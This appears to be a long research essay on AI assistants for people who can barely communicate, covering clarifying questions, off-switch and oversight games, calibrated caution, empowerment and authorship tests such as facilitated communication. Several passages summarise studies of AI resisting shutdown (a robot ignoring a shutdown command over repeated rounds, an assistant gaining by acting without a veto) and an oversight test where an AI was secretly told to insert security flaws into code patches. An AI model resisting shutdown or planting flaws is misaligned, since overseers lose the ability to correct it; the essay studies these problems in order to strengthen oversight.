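The value of an answer also depends on how well the assistant uses it. Huang and colleagues' training method, CLEAT, measures this value directly by running an agent several times from the same point in a conversation with the same simulated user. In some runs, the agent first asks about a particular topic, such as the travel date. In others, it carries on as it normally would, and may still ask something later. The question's value to that agent is the difference in average success between the two sets of runs.

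A small predictor learns to estimate this difference, and the agent learns from the runs that went well. The researchers then repeat the measurements, because a better agent may make better use of an answer or do better without one. When they stopped updating the predictor after the first round, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points. After training, the agent asks the question with the highest estimated value if that value is above zero.

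With a small language model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. In travel planning it scored 63.7 percent, compared with 50.5 percent for the next-best method and 26.7 percent for the untrained model. When expected information gain, rather than value, guided which questions to explore in training, scores were lower in all six settings compared. In two kinds of customer service, they were lower than with no guidance at all. The informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task.

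This kind of training needs simulated users, because no patient could relive the same conversation many times while an agent compared its options. The result can still help real people. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed up to 15 details from long descriptions of photographs and rewarded a model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With one question per missing detail, the untrained model recovered 28 percent of the details and the trained one 78 percent. In 456 sessions, 76 people then tried to recreate photographs with the help of both models. They got significantly closer to the originals with the trained model, in less time and with fewer questions.

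In the simulations, though, the trained model's questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's, and the answers were 7 to 10 words longer. Seven more words would take the man with the implant speller over half an hour. Training for someone like him should penalize the time each answer takes as well as the number of questions. When the trained models could decide how much to ask, they also stopped too early, which reduced the share of details they recovered by 7 to 13 percentage points.

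### When the answer arrives

An answer that arrives late may help little because the assistant has already built on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* using 84 tasks for AI agents, each missing necessary information. They supplied the information 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the way through, and compared the results with runs in which the agent had it from the start or never got it. The study covered four models and more than 6,000 runs.

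The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts on one set of short tasks using software tools.

| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost most of its value within the first third of the task. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their results do not support this as a general claim. In code repair, learning the goal 90 percent of the way through still raised success from 46 to 71 percent. However, some of those tasks took only one action, so the "late" information came at the start.

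The researchers also let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, and its first question came, on average, 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, typically halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

The agents in the main experiment got the information instantly. If a reply takes ten minutes, the assistant has to ask ten minutes earlier to get it in time. It should ask about the goal first and spend the wait on work that will be needed whatever the answer is. For example, an aide can prepare the man's wheelchair while waiting to hear where he wants to go.

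### Sharing one person's attention

A locked-in adult may have a nurse, a relative, a therapist and a computer all waiting for answers. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study a similar problem in which several AI agents share one person. The person isn't always available and can answer at most one question per period. While waiting, an agent can search existing records for the answer or continue with the parts of its task that don't depend on it. If it finds the answer, it withdraws the question.

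An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask earlier than an idle one, because the person can answer while it works. An idle agent whose question is waiting should keep searching as long as

chance of finding the answer × (cost of an answer + expected cost of the wait) > cost of searching.

Suppose a nurse has a 20 percent chance of finding the man's preferred head position in his notes. Asking him would take 10 minutes of his effort, and he won't be alert for another hour, so finding the answer in the notes would save him 70 minutes. If everyone's minutes count equally, it is worth looking for up to 14 minutes, which is 20 percent of 70.

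Wang and colleagues also prove that no ranking that scores each question separately can always put the best one first. In one example, the records probably contain the answer to an urgent question but not to a less urgent one. If there are no other questions, the person should answer the urgent one first. But if a third agent needs something that only the person knows, the person should start with the less urgent question while the agent with the urgent one searches the records. That search will probably succeed, so the person can answer the third agent next.

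The researchers' policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 0.07 percent above the minimum and 18 to 31 percent below the costs of three simple rules, such as always asking. They also tested the policy with language-model agents that made purchasing decisions. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching had a high cost, the policy's average cost was 11 percent lower than that of a policy that ignored competition between questions. The reduction varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, but the average was close to the mathematical model's prediction. When the person was always available and searching had a high cost, the two policies had the same cost.

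In these tests, a script that always answered correctly stood in for the person, and the agents never acted on a guess. A real person with a noisy channel would have to answer some questions twice, so the queue would be longer and coordination would probably be more valuable. In a hospital room, one staff member could keep a shared list of waiting questions and cross out the answered ones.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

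Most of these results come from language models that play the user and type fluent sentences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. An assistant that learns from them may rely on more help than a real person gives.

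*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulated user could also change an agent's success rate by as much as 9 percentage points. The study recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. They may be even poorer substitutes for people whose way of communicating appears even less often in a model's training data. Existing checks can miss serious faults in simulated users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that three sets of tests all failed to detect when a simulated user favoured one agent over the others.

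In a small check by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, nine people read conversations and judged whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, including 64 of its 71 acceptances but only 8 of its 18 rejections. Several of the answers they accepted did conflict with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore correct REVOIR less often than the simulated ones did, which would weaken the case for acting first.

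The researchers also tested an inattentive simulated user, which replied to a fifth of the questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers of the methods compared when it could not be corrected afterwards. But an assistant can recognise such a reply as a missing answer, and the test did not include errors in which a noisy channel turns a yes into a no.

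None of these studies tested a locked-in adult or a young child. An assistant for someone who can answer yes or no could be tested with practice goals. A relative would give the person a goal that the assistant doesn't know, such as "tonight, pretend you want the window open". The relative would then record how often the assistant gets it right, how many minutes of answering it takes and how tired the person is afterwards. Repeating the test with a simple rule, such as asking about the most likely wish until two answers agree, would show whether calculating the value of each question helps that person.

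## Acting when the goal is still uncertain

On some days, the man with ALS could not control his implant well enough to start spelling. An aide who suspects on such a day that something is wrong can't find out by asking him. The aide has to decide what to do based on what already seems probable, and one option is to leave him as he is.

Suppose the aide thinks there is a 30 percent chance that his position is causing him pain and a 70 percent chance that he is comfortable and wants to sleep. The table gives the value of three responses in each case, where 0 is the best possible outcome for that case.

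| Response | He is in pain | He is comfortable | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | −10 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Give a strong painkiller that makes him drowsy | 0 | −4 | −2.8 |
| Shift his position slightly | −2 | −1 | −1.3 |

An aide who acted on the more likely possibility would leave him alone, which has the lowest expected value. Shifting his position is tolerable under both possibilities, though it is not the best response to either. With these numbers, the aide should leave him alone only if the chance of pain is below 11 percent, and should give the painkiller only if it is above 60 percent. If a designer scored inaction as 0 in every case, the aide would leave him in pain.

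### Reversible actions and small trials

A reversible action makes sense when the aide expects to know more later. The aide can remove a blanket in seconds, while a sedative takes hours to wear off. But the man can't take the blanket off or call anyone, so if it makes him too hot, he stays that way until somebody checks on him. Reversibility therefore depends on both the action and how often someone checks. The effects of waiting can also be hard to reverse, since several hours in one position can cause a pressure sore that takes weeks to heal.

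A small trial suits someone who can reject things but can't answer questions. If the woman who stiffens when she dislikes something seems upset by the radio, an aide can turn it off for five minutes and watch her. Doctors sometimes give a low dose of painkiller to a patient who can't report pain, to see whether the patient becomes less restless. Restlessness can pass without treatment, so one apparent success is weak evidence. An aide can't learn anything from a trial if the person has no visible way to react.

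### The one-bit veto

If the person can send even one signal, the assistant can offer a veto. It announces what it is about to do, waits, and goes ahead unless the person objects. An objection takes only one bit, even when identifying the right action would take twenty. The person can also stop a wrong action before it does harm, rather than correct it afterward.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why an assistant might welcome a veto. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

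The robot's objective is to do whatever is best for the human. If the human allows every good action and stops every bad one, waiting for the human's decision yields the action's value to the human, U, when U is positive and 0 otherwise. This is at least as good as acting at once or switching off, and strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

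For example, suppose an aide is about to sit the man up for visitors. This is worth 1 if he wants it and −4 if he doesn't. The table shows the expected value of acting at once and of waiting for a possible veto. It assumes that waiting carries no penalty and that errors are equally likely in both directions.

| Aide's confidence that he wants it | Act at once | Wait, no errors | Wait, 13.4% errors | Waiting pays if errors are below |
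|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 31% |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 17% |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 4% |

An aide who is 90 percent sure should offer the veto despite the implant's 13.4 percent error rate. By the same calculation, an aide who is 99 percent sure should go ahead without waiting, because most vetoes would be mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

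Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(correction)

E[π′] measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's worth. P(correction) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term shrinks as the robot becomes more certain or the human's decisions become more random. The second term is the loss the corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U.

In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Too much doubt made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

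### Should a stop depend on the assistant's confidence?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch, but that this argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Their formula, however, does not distinguish between these cases. It treats a locked-in man whose signals are wrong 13.4 percent of the time the same as someone who makes the wrong decision 13.4 percent of the time, so a confident robot would overrule both.

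*New paper*, a summary by the AI safety institute MIRI of a reply by Carey, argues that a stop command should work under weaker assumptions. The command might require only that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than the robot's whole set of beliefs about what people want. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out another gap in the off-switch result, which assumes the robot is already trying to maximise the human's utility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead specifies a small set of goals that guarantee an assistant will accept being switched off in a version of the off-switch game.

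When an adult who has authority over their own life signals a stop, the assistant should treat it as an instruction and obey, however confident it is about what the person wants. The person can then stop the assistant without changing its estimate of what they want, which matters when an inference ceiling prevents any signal from changing that estimate. The assistant will sometimes obey a stop that the person never meant to send, but it can limit the effect of these mistakes by pausing and checking instead of abandoning the action.

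### When the stop is slow or unreliable

A stop can get lost, or it can arrive when the person didn't send it. Only these false stops give the assistant a reason to bypass the veto. If the aide in the example is 90 percent sure and four in ten of the man's stops get lost, waiting is still worth 0.74, compared with 0.50 for acting at once. Even if every stop got lost, the aide would do no worse than without a veto. False stops block actions that the man wants, so if they happened more than 44 percent of the time, waiting would be worth less than acting at once.

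Missing stops are also dangerous because the aide may take silence for agreement. The man with the thumb button was often slow to press it, so an aide who announced "I'm lowering the bed" and started 15 seconds later would miss roughly four in ten of his stops. The aide should wait long enough to catch nearly all of them, and lower the bed in stages so that a late stop still helps. If the man may be asleep, or the action is hard to undo, the aide should require a yes rather than act on silence.

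Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, show that repeated interaction can also give a robot a reason to ignore a shutdown command. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds to act. One action is worth −1 and another is worth 1, but the robot doesn't know these values. It proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot concludes that this action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to find a better one, so it does best to stay on and propose the other.

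Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but lets the robot continue. If the human still chooses "off", the robot no longer has a reason to resist. A person with a single switch could press once for "not this" and many times for "stop everything". Someone who tires easily might need a carer to watch for the "stop everything" signal.

People make more mistakes when they judge long plans, so an assistant can ask for approval of one small step at a time. But a robot that asked before picking up every mug would be useless. If it instead announces each step and goes ahead unless the person objects, the person has to answer less often but still has to listen to every announcement.

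### When the assistant knows more than the person

A person can't use a veto well without knowing what they are stopping. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two systems the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

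| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even a well-meaning assistant with a perfectly rational human will sometimes do better by acting without giving the human a chance to veto.

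The conflict disappears if the assistant also tells the human which code it has, because the human can then allow exactly the right combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can share everything it has observed can always defer without any loss. This is encouraging for a locked-in adult, who can usually listen to a full explanation even if the reply is a single bit. But partial improvements in communication can reduce deference. The researchers also construct games in which the best assistant defers less after it gains an extra message, or after the human loses one.

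*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and penalizes the use of human attention. At each step, the AI either acts alone or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change the action only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Under certain conditions on their rewards, whenever the AI gains by acting alone instead of asking, the human is no worse off. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing, but then the result is true almost by definition.

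In a test on 30 new tool-use tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, the trained AI asked at 99.4 percent of risky decisions and 3.9 percent of safe ones. Another language model played the human, and the designers had marked the risky steps beforehand. The result suggests that if a patient or family can say which actions are risky, an assistant can learn when to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for a simple game in which both sides have private information. If asking carries a penalty, the best assistant in that game never asks when its own information shows that the action is good.

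### Giving the person more control

An assistant can also help without guessing the goal, by making it easier for the person to reach many different outcomes. *Empowerment* measures how much influence someone's actions have on what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it for a situation s as

E(s) = max I(actions; later state | s)

I is the mutual information, the number of bits the person's actions carry about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose those actions. If every action has a predictable effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Three open doors to three different rooms give log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and a fourth door to one of the same rooms adds nothing.

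The empowerment of someone who can only answer yes or no can't exceed the capacity of the channel. Ten error-free signals give at most 10 bits of empowerment, and ten signals at the implant's accuracy give at most 4.3. If nobody responds to the signals, they give none. An assistant can therefore empower such a person mainly by improving the channel and making sure every signal has an effect.

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where four blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid. An assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go.

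| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistant inferred the person's goal faster when the list of candidates was short and contained the right goal. Otherwise the assistant often pushed a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither made further progress.

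The researchers also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a program that could adjust their controls. Rewarding the program for an approximate measure of empowerment raised successful landings from 17 to 33 percent, mostly because the craft became steadier. But when this reward was too large, the program kept the craft hovering and prevented any landing, because the reward favored keeping options open and landing in one place rules out landing anywhere else.

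People often want fewer options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family that decides to have a child, which leaves them fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options would obstruct them. The paper's method instead measures the influence of the actions a person actually takes, rather than of every action they could take. In a cooking game with a cramped kitchen, an assistant using this method scored 91, compared with 39 for one that inferred the person's reward and 69 for one that acted randomly. However, the cooks were simulated, and the method requires observing all their actions.

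In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to writing code. They train an assistant to complete whatever is predictable and stop where the programmer has a real choice. For each training example, they use the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time, and deleted 26 percent fewer of the characters they had accepted. An aide could work the same way by getting someone washed and ready without questions, then stopping to ask which shirt they want.

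*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that assisting a user can reduce a bystander's power. For example, if an assistant gave one person full control of the lights in a shared bedroom, the other might be unable to sleep.

### Calibrating how cautious to be

An AI assistant that acts many times a day needs a general rule for how much risk to take. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose one that compares every action with a safe default, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score both. The assistant then picks the action with the highest value of

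U(action) − λ Σ |qᵢ(action) − qᵢ(default)|

U is the assistant's own estimate of the action's worth, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and λ sets how cautious the assistant is. After each decision, the system records a harm ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates its caution:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the average harm that the designer will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ changes. Caution rises after a harmful action and slowly falls after safe ones. After T decisions, the average harm is at most

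α + [(λ* − λ₀)/η + 1] / T

where λ₀ is the starting level of caution and λ* is a level at which the assistant always chooses the default. If λ₀ is 0, λ* is 1, η is 0.1 and α is 5 percent, the guarantee is only 16 percent after 100 decisions, but it tightens to 6.1 percent after 1,000.

Overman and Bayati tested the rule on 300 software repairs. An AI wrote three patches for each, and in about half of the cases it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. A weaker model judged each patch ten times, and the default was the patch made with the least effort. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated result for a system that chooses at random between the default and the most thorough patch, at whatever rate gives the same share of flawed patches.

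| Rule | Flawed patches chosen | Repairs that worked | Random choice with as many flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rule kept close to its targets, but at the 5 percent target it halved the number of working repairs compared with no oversight. It was also only slightly better than choosing at random, so the overseers seem to have added little in this test. Oversight reduced performance much less in a text adventure game. With a target of 15 percent, ethical violations fell from 21.5 to 12.7 percent, and the AI scored about as well as without oversight.

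The guarantee requires the system to observe harm after each decision. Overman and Bayati show that it still holds with limited delays and random errors in the reports. But a person who can barely communicate will leave many harms unreported, so the reports will consistently undercount harm. If the man with ALS could report only half of the harms, the rule could hold reported harm at 5 percent while the true figure was 10 percent. Overman and Bayati also say that the rule is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls only average harm.

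The guarantee also requires a harmless default, but doing nothing is not harmless for someone in pain. Each report of pain would make the assistant more cautious, so it would more often do nothing and leave the person in more pain. A better default here is a care routine that includes regular checks and changes of position.

### Standing instructions and routine review

Care staff already work from defaults of this kind. A doctor's order for pain relief "as needed" usually names the drug, the dose, the reason for giving it, the shortest interval between doses and the maximum daily dose. The nurse judges whether the patient seems to be in pain, but has to call the doctor before going beyond the order. The daily maximum applies to every patient every day, unlike a rule that controls average harm.

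On days when the man with ALS can't spell, an aide can also follow the standing instructions he spelled himself, such as the one about his headrest. For matters he has never mentioned, the plan should rest on the best interpretation of his will and preferences. An AI assistant could use the same kind of plan, which might let it adjust the lights freely, require it to give him a chance to veto being moved, and forbid it to change his medication.

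Standing instructions can become outdated, and some routines suit the staff more than the patient. Turning him every few hours protects his skin but may also wake him every night. Each instruction therefore needs a review date, and the aide should record every decision made without him. When his implant next works well, the aide can ask him first about the decision that would hurt him most if it were wrong.

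## Testing whether a message is the principal's own

Before acting on a message, people need to establish its *authorship*, meaning whether its content came from the person or from whoever helped produce it. When the man with ALS wanted his head kept straight, his speller produced "kop?f immerlqz gerad", and the mistakes were some evidence that nobody had tidied up his words. A language model could easily turn that string into "Please always keep my head straight", but it could also turn random letters into an equally polite request, and his family could not tell from the text which request was his.

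By Bayes' rule, a message is evidence of a wish only if it is more likely when the person has that wish than when they don't. A message that the helper would produce either way carries no information about the person, however convincing it sounds. Helpers can produce such messages without noticing, as thousands of sincere teachers and parents probably did with facilitated communication.

### Facilitated communication

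In *facilitated communication*, a facilitator supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person points to letters on a keyboard or printed card. Rosemary Crossley first used it in Australia in the 1970s, with teenagers who had cerebral palsy. It reached the United States around 1990 and spread among people with autism or intellectual disabilities. Children who had never seemed able to read began to produce whole sentences.

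Some sentences typed through facilitated communication accused people of sexual abuse, so courts needed to know who had written them. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* (Faure, Legou and Gepner, 2021) describes a test of one accuser. Every answer was right when the facilitator had the same information as the accuser, and nearly every answer was wrong when the facilitator had different information.

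In a *message-passing test*, the tester shows the person something that the facilitator can't see and asks the pair to type what it was. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) describes a 1993 version in which a T-shaped screen let the tester show each partner a separate picture. The pairs typed the right name only when both partners had the same picture. Most other controlled tests of the 1990s gave similar results, although Faure and colleagues point to a few with evidence that some users typed their own words.

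The usual explanation is that facilitators steer the hand with small unconscious movements, as people at a séance move a pointer. Facilitators are often surprised to learn that they wrote the messages.

### Eleven pupils in Finland

Saloviita and colleagues tested every pupil who used facilitated communication at the two schools in a Finnish city that were known to use it regularly, because a negative test of a few selected people would leave open the possibility that the method works for others. The 11 pupils were aged 7 to 15, had autism, Down syndrome or other severe disabilities, and had used the method for one to three years. School staff judged from the typed messages that six of them had normal or even superior intelligence.

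The researchers tried to make the test feel ordinary. The school's speech therapist ran it, with facilitators the school considered its most successful. The facilitators closed their eyes while she showed the pupil an item, so she needed no screen. She accepted rough spellings and similar words, because defenders had suggested users might struggle to find the exact word.

| Task | What the facilitator knew | Correct answers |
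|---|---|---|
| Name an object | Saw the object | 63 of 72 |
| Name an object | Did not see the object | 1 of 41 |
| Name a picture | Saw different pictures | 0 of 34 |
| Describe a picture | Had a one-word hint | 0 of 35 |
| Copy written words | Saw the same words | 18 of 28 |
| Copy written words | Saw different words | 2 of 72 |
| Type the pupil's own name | Knew the name but could not see the keyboard | 0 of 8 |

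Altogether, the pairs got 81 of 100 answers right when the facilitator could see the item, and 3 of 190 when the facilitator could not see the item or the keyboard. One of the three correct answers was "pocketknife", an object that had appeared earlier in the tests. The same pair had just typed it for a ball.

Anxiety does not explain the wrong answers, though defenders often blame it for failures. A frightened pupil might type nonsense or refuse to type, but could not know a word that only the facilitator had seen. Yet when the two partners saw different words, the facilitator's word appeared in 35 of the 72 answers. In another task, the pupils saw a sleeping rabbit while their facilitators had only the hint "sleeps". Four of the eight answers mentioned sleeping, including one about a girl asleep in bed at night, but none mentioned a rabbit.

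The therapist also turned the keyboard face down while the facilitators had their eyes closed. Two pupils turned it back over, and the others kept tapping the blank side.

Some pupils wrote better alone than with a facilitator. One boy could write his name with a pen, but the result with his facilitator was "gåujy". A girl who could type "teddy eats honey" by herself produced only nonsense with a facilitator. Most of the pupils could also point without help. Eight of the ten who took a pointing test found every picture the therapist named, but only two could find the letters she named.

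The facilitators weren't blindfolded, so they could have peeked, but peeking would have raised the scores. After the researchers reported their results, the special school stopped using the method, but the other school continued.

### What the defenders' evidence shows

Faure and colleagues looked for evidence of authorship by attaching motion sensors to the index fingers of a deaf, autistic boy of 17 and his facilitator. His finger began to accelerate before hers in 83 percent of cases when she held his hand. When she supported only his elbow, her finger often showed no detectable movement.

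This is reasonable evidence that the boy was not limp. It does not show who chose the letters, because a facilitator can steer a moving hand by resisting it in some directions. The sensors also could not detect pressure from the facilitator's arm, as the researchers acknowledge, and the sample with hand support lasted 63 seconds. On his own, the boy could type about 50 words but no sentences. A tester could have shown him pictures of things he could name alone, and checked whether he could still name them with a facilitator who had not seen the pictures.

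In *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (2023), Nicoli, Pavon and colleagues studied the style of texts from 17 Italian users at two centres. If facilitators write everything, texts from the same facilitator should be similar in style whoever the user is. But a program that compared two halves of each user's work with one facilitator nearly always matched the halves correctly. At the centre where users had several facilitators, texts that shared only a user were about as similar as texts that shared only a facilitator.

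Something about the user evidently affects the text, but it may not be the user's thoughts. A facilitator may write differently for someone she imagines as a poet. One user may have had more sessions about swimming, and another's arm may tend to drift towards certain keys. Nicoli and colleagues reply that a facilitator would have to keep as many as ten imitated styles distinct, which nobody has shown to be possible. That makes deliberate imitation unlikely, but it doesn't rule out differences in topic or movement. They also say that their method can't determine whose thoughts a text expresses.

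Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022), in *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, argue that researchers should start by presuming that nonspeaking autistic people can communicate. Standard intelligence tests often underestimate them, and unfamiliar tests can overwhelm people who are anxious or very sensitive to noise and light. Heyworth and colleagues also count more than 100 articles that support facilitated communication and about 40 that don't. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because Saloviita and colleagues found that since 1999 every study that controlled what the facilitator knew had gone against the method, while every study that didn't had supported it.

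The presumption of competence is a good reason to keep offering someone ways to communicate, as is the least dangerous assumption discussed earlier, but it is a poor reason to accept a particular message as their own. Attributing a teacher's thoughts to a girl wrongs her more if she has thoughts of her own. Schlosser and Prabhu (2024), in *Interrogating Neurotypical Bias in Facilitated Communication*, point out that other AAC methods with good evidence can support people who speak very little, so rejecting facilitated communication does not mean leaving them without a way to communicate.

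### Letterboards

In newer methods, the helper usually doesn't touch the person. Soma Mukhopadhyay developed the *rapid prompting method* for her autistic son nearly 30 years ago, according to The Transmitter's *Rapid prompting method*. A helper holds up a letter board and encourages the person with words and gestures as they point. *Spelling to communicate* works similarly. Without touch, the helper can't push the person's finger, but might still give cues by tilting the board, changing tone or prompting again after a wrong letter.

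*Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (Schlosser, Howard and colleagues, July 2026) looked for studies that could demonstrate who wrote the messages produced with these methods. The search found 5,856 publications, and none qualified, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. The review recommends that people stop using the methods until independent tests show that they work.

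A review that finds no suitable studies can't show that a method fails. The nearest thing to a direct test is a study due to appear in a journal in 2018. It found no authentic communication, but it involved only one mother and son, and the researchers withdrew it after the mother revoked her consent.

Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, objects that the review left out eye-tracking and other standard methods. His own study, *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (2020), recorded where nine letterboard users looked. They typically looked at a letter about half a second before pointing to it, according to The Transmitter's *Debate unfurls over inclusivity and authenticity in research*. Heyworth and colleagues think that the speed and pattern of these glances rule out cues from the helper. The glances suggest that the users were aiming at particular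 letters, but someone who had just picked up a cue would also look at the letter before pointing to it.

Jaswal avoided a message-passing test because an unfamiliar setting might make participants anxious. Katharine Beals, a critic of assisted typing methods, asks why wearing eye-tracking headgear would not also make them anxious. *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, a commentary by Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026), calls for more research but not for more message-passing tests. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited the commentary, disagrees about the tests. He thinks the methods may help some people, particularly those who go on to type independently, and that testing a large enough group would show whom they help.

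Amaral's position seems the most sensible because it treats authorship as a separate question for each person. If someone types with no helper in sight, that largely settles who wrote those messages. It does not show who wrote the messages they produced with a helper years earlier, or who is writing another person's messages now.

### Sentences from a language model

A language model can add far more to a message than a facilitator's hand can. In *abbreviation expansion*, a person types only the first letter of each word and the model proposes full sentences. "P k m h s" could mean "please keep my head straight" or "perhaps Karl might help Susan", so the model uses the conversation to choose between them. In 2024 Shanqing Cai and colleagues reported that two people with ALS who typed with their eyes were 29 to 60 percent faster with such a system. Other programs turn a few keywords into a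 sentence or offer complete replies to what a partner has said.

People with brain implants have started to use such replies too. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 on Brad Smith, who has ALS and a Neuralink implant. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith picked a chatbot's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots.

Picking one of four replies sends at most 2 bits. A 100-character reply, at about 1.1 bits per character under a good language model, contains about 110 bits, so nearly all of them come from the software. This may not matter if the person would happily have said the same thing in other words, but it matters a great deal if none of the four replies was what they meant and they picked the closest.

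*I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela et al., 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of using such a system. Tobias Weinberg, who has relied on AAC for more than a decade, trained a language model on seven months of his own conversations and then used it for three months. He accepted suggestions in only 153 of 6,564 messages. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, since he accepted suggestions when they fit what he wanted to say. The speeds also varied widely.

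The suggestions also affected what Weinberg said. While he was describing a research project, the model added that the researcher had "later analyzed the themes in the responses". He hadn't planned to say this, but he accepted it because it was accurate. Over time he noticed that the model's suggestions steered conversations towards familiar topics and phrases. They sometimes mentioned his religious background when it was irrelevant. One friend admitted to always wondering whether Weinberg or the AI was talking.

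Experiments with other writers show a similar influence. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had roughly 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side, and the assistant shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

Weinberg could easily ignore a bad suggestion because he types quickly. A man who spells one character a minute might need half an hour to replace a sentence that is nearly right. Frisch and colleagues expect people to accept longer suggestions as they tire, so the model's share of the message would grow just when the person is least able to correct it. They propose letting people review their own logs later and rate how well each message matched what they meant. The software could help by marking which words the person selected and which it added.

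### Three tests for an AI assistant

A tester can adapt the message-passing test to an AI assistant by hiding the answer from it. The tester turns off the assistant's camera and microphone, shows the person a randomly chosen picture, and then asks the person to communicate what it was. Nobody who knows the answer should help with the signals or talk to the assistant. In some trials, the tester should also give the assistant a false hint, such as "it's probably the dog". If the assistant keeps reporting a dog, the message is coming from the hint.

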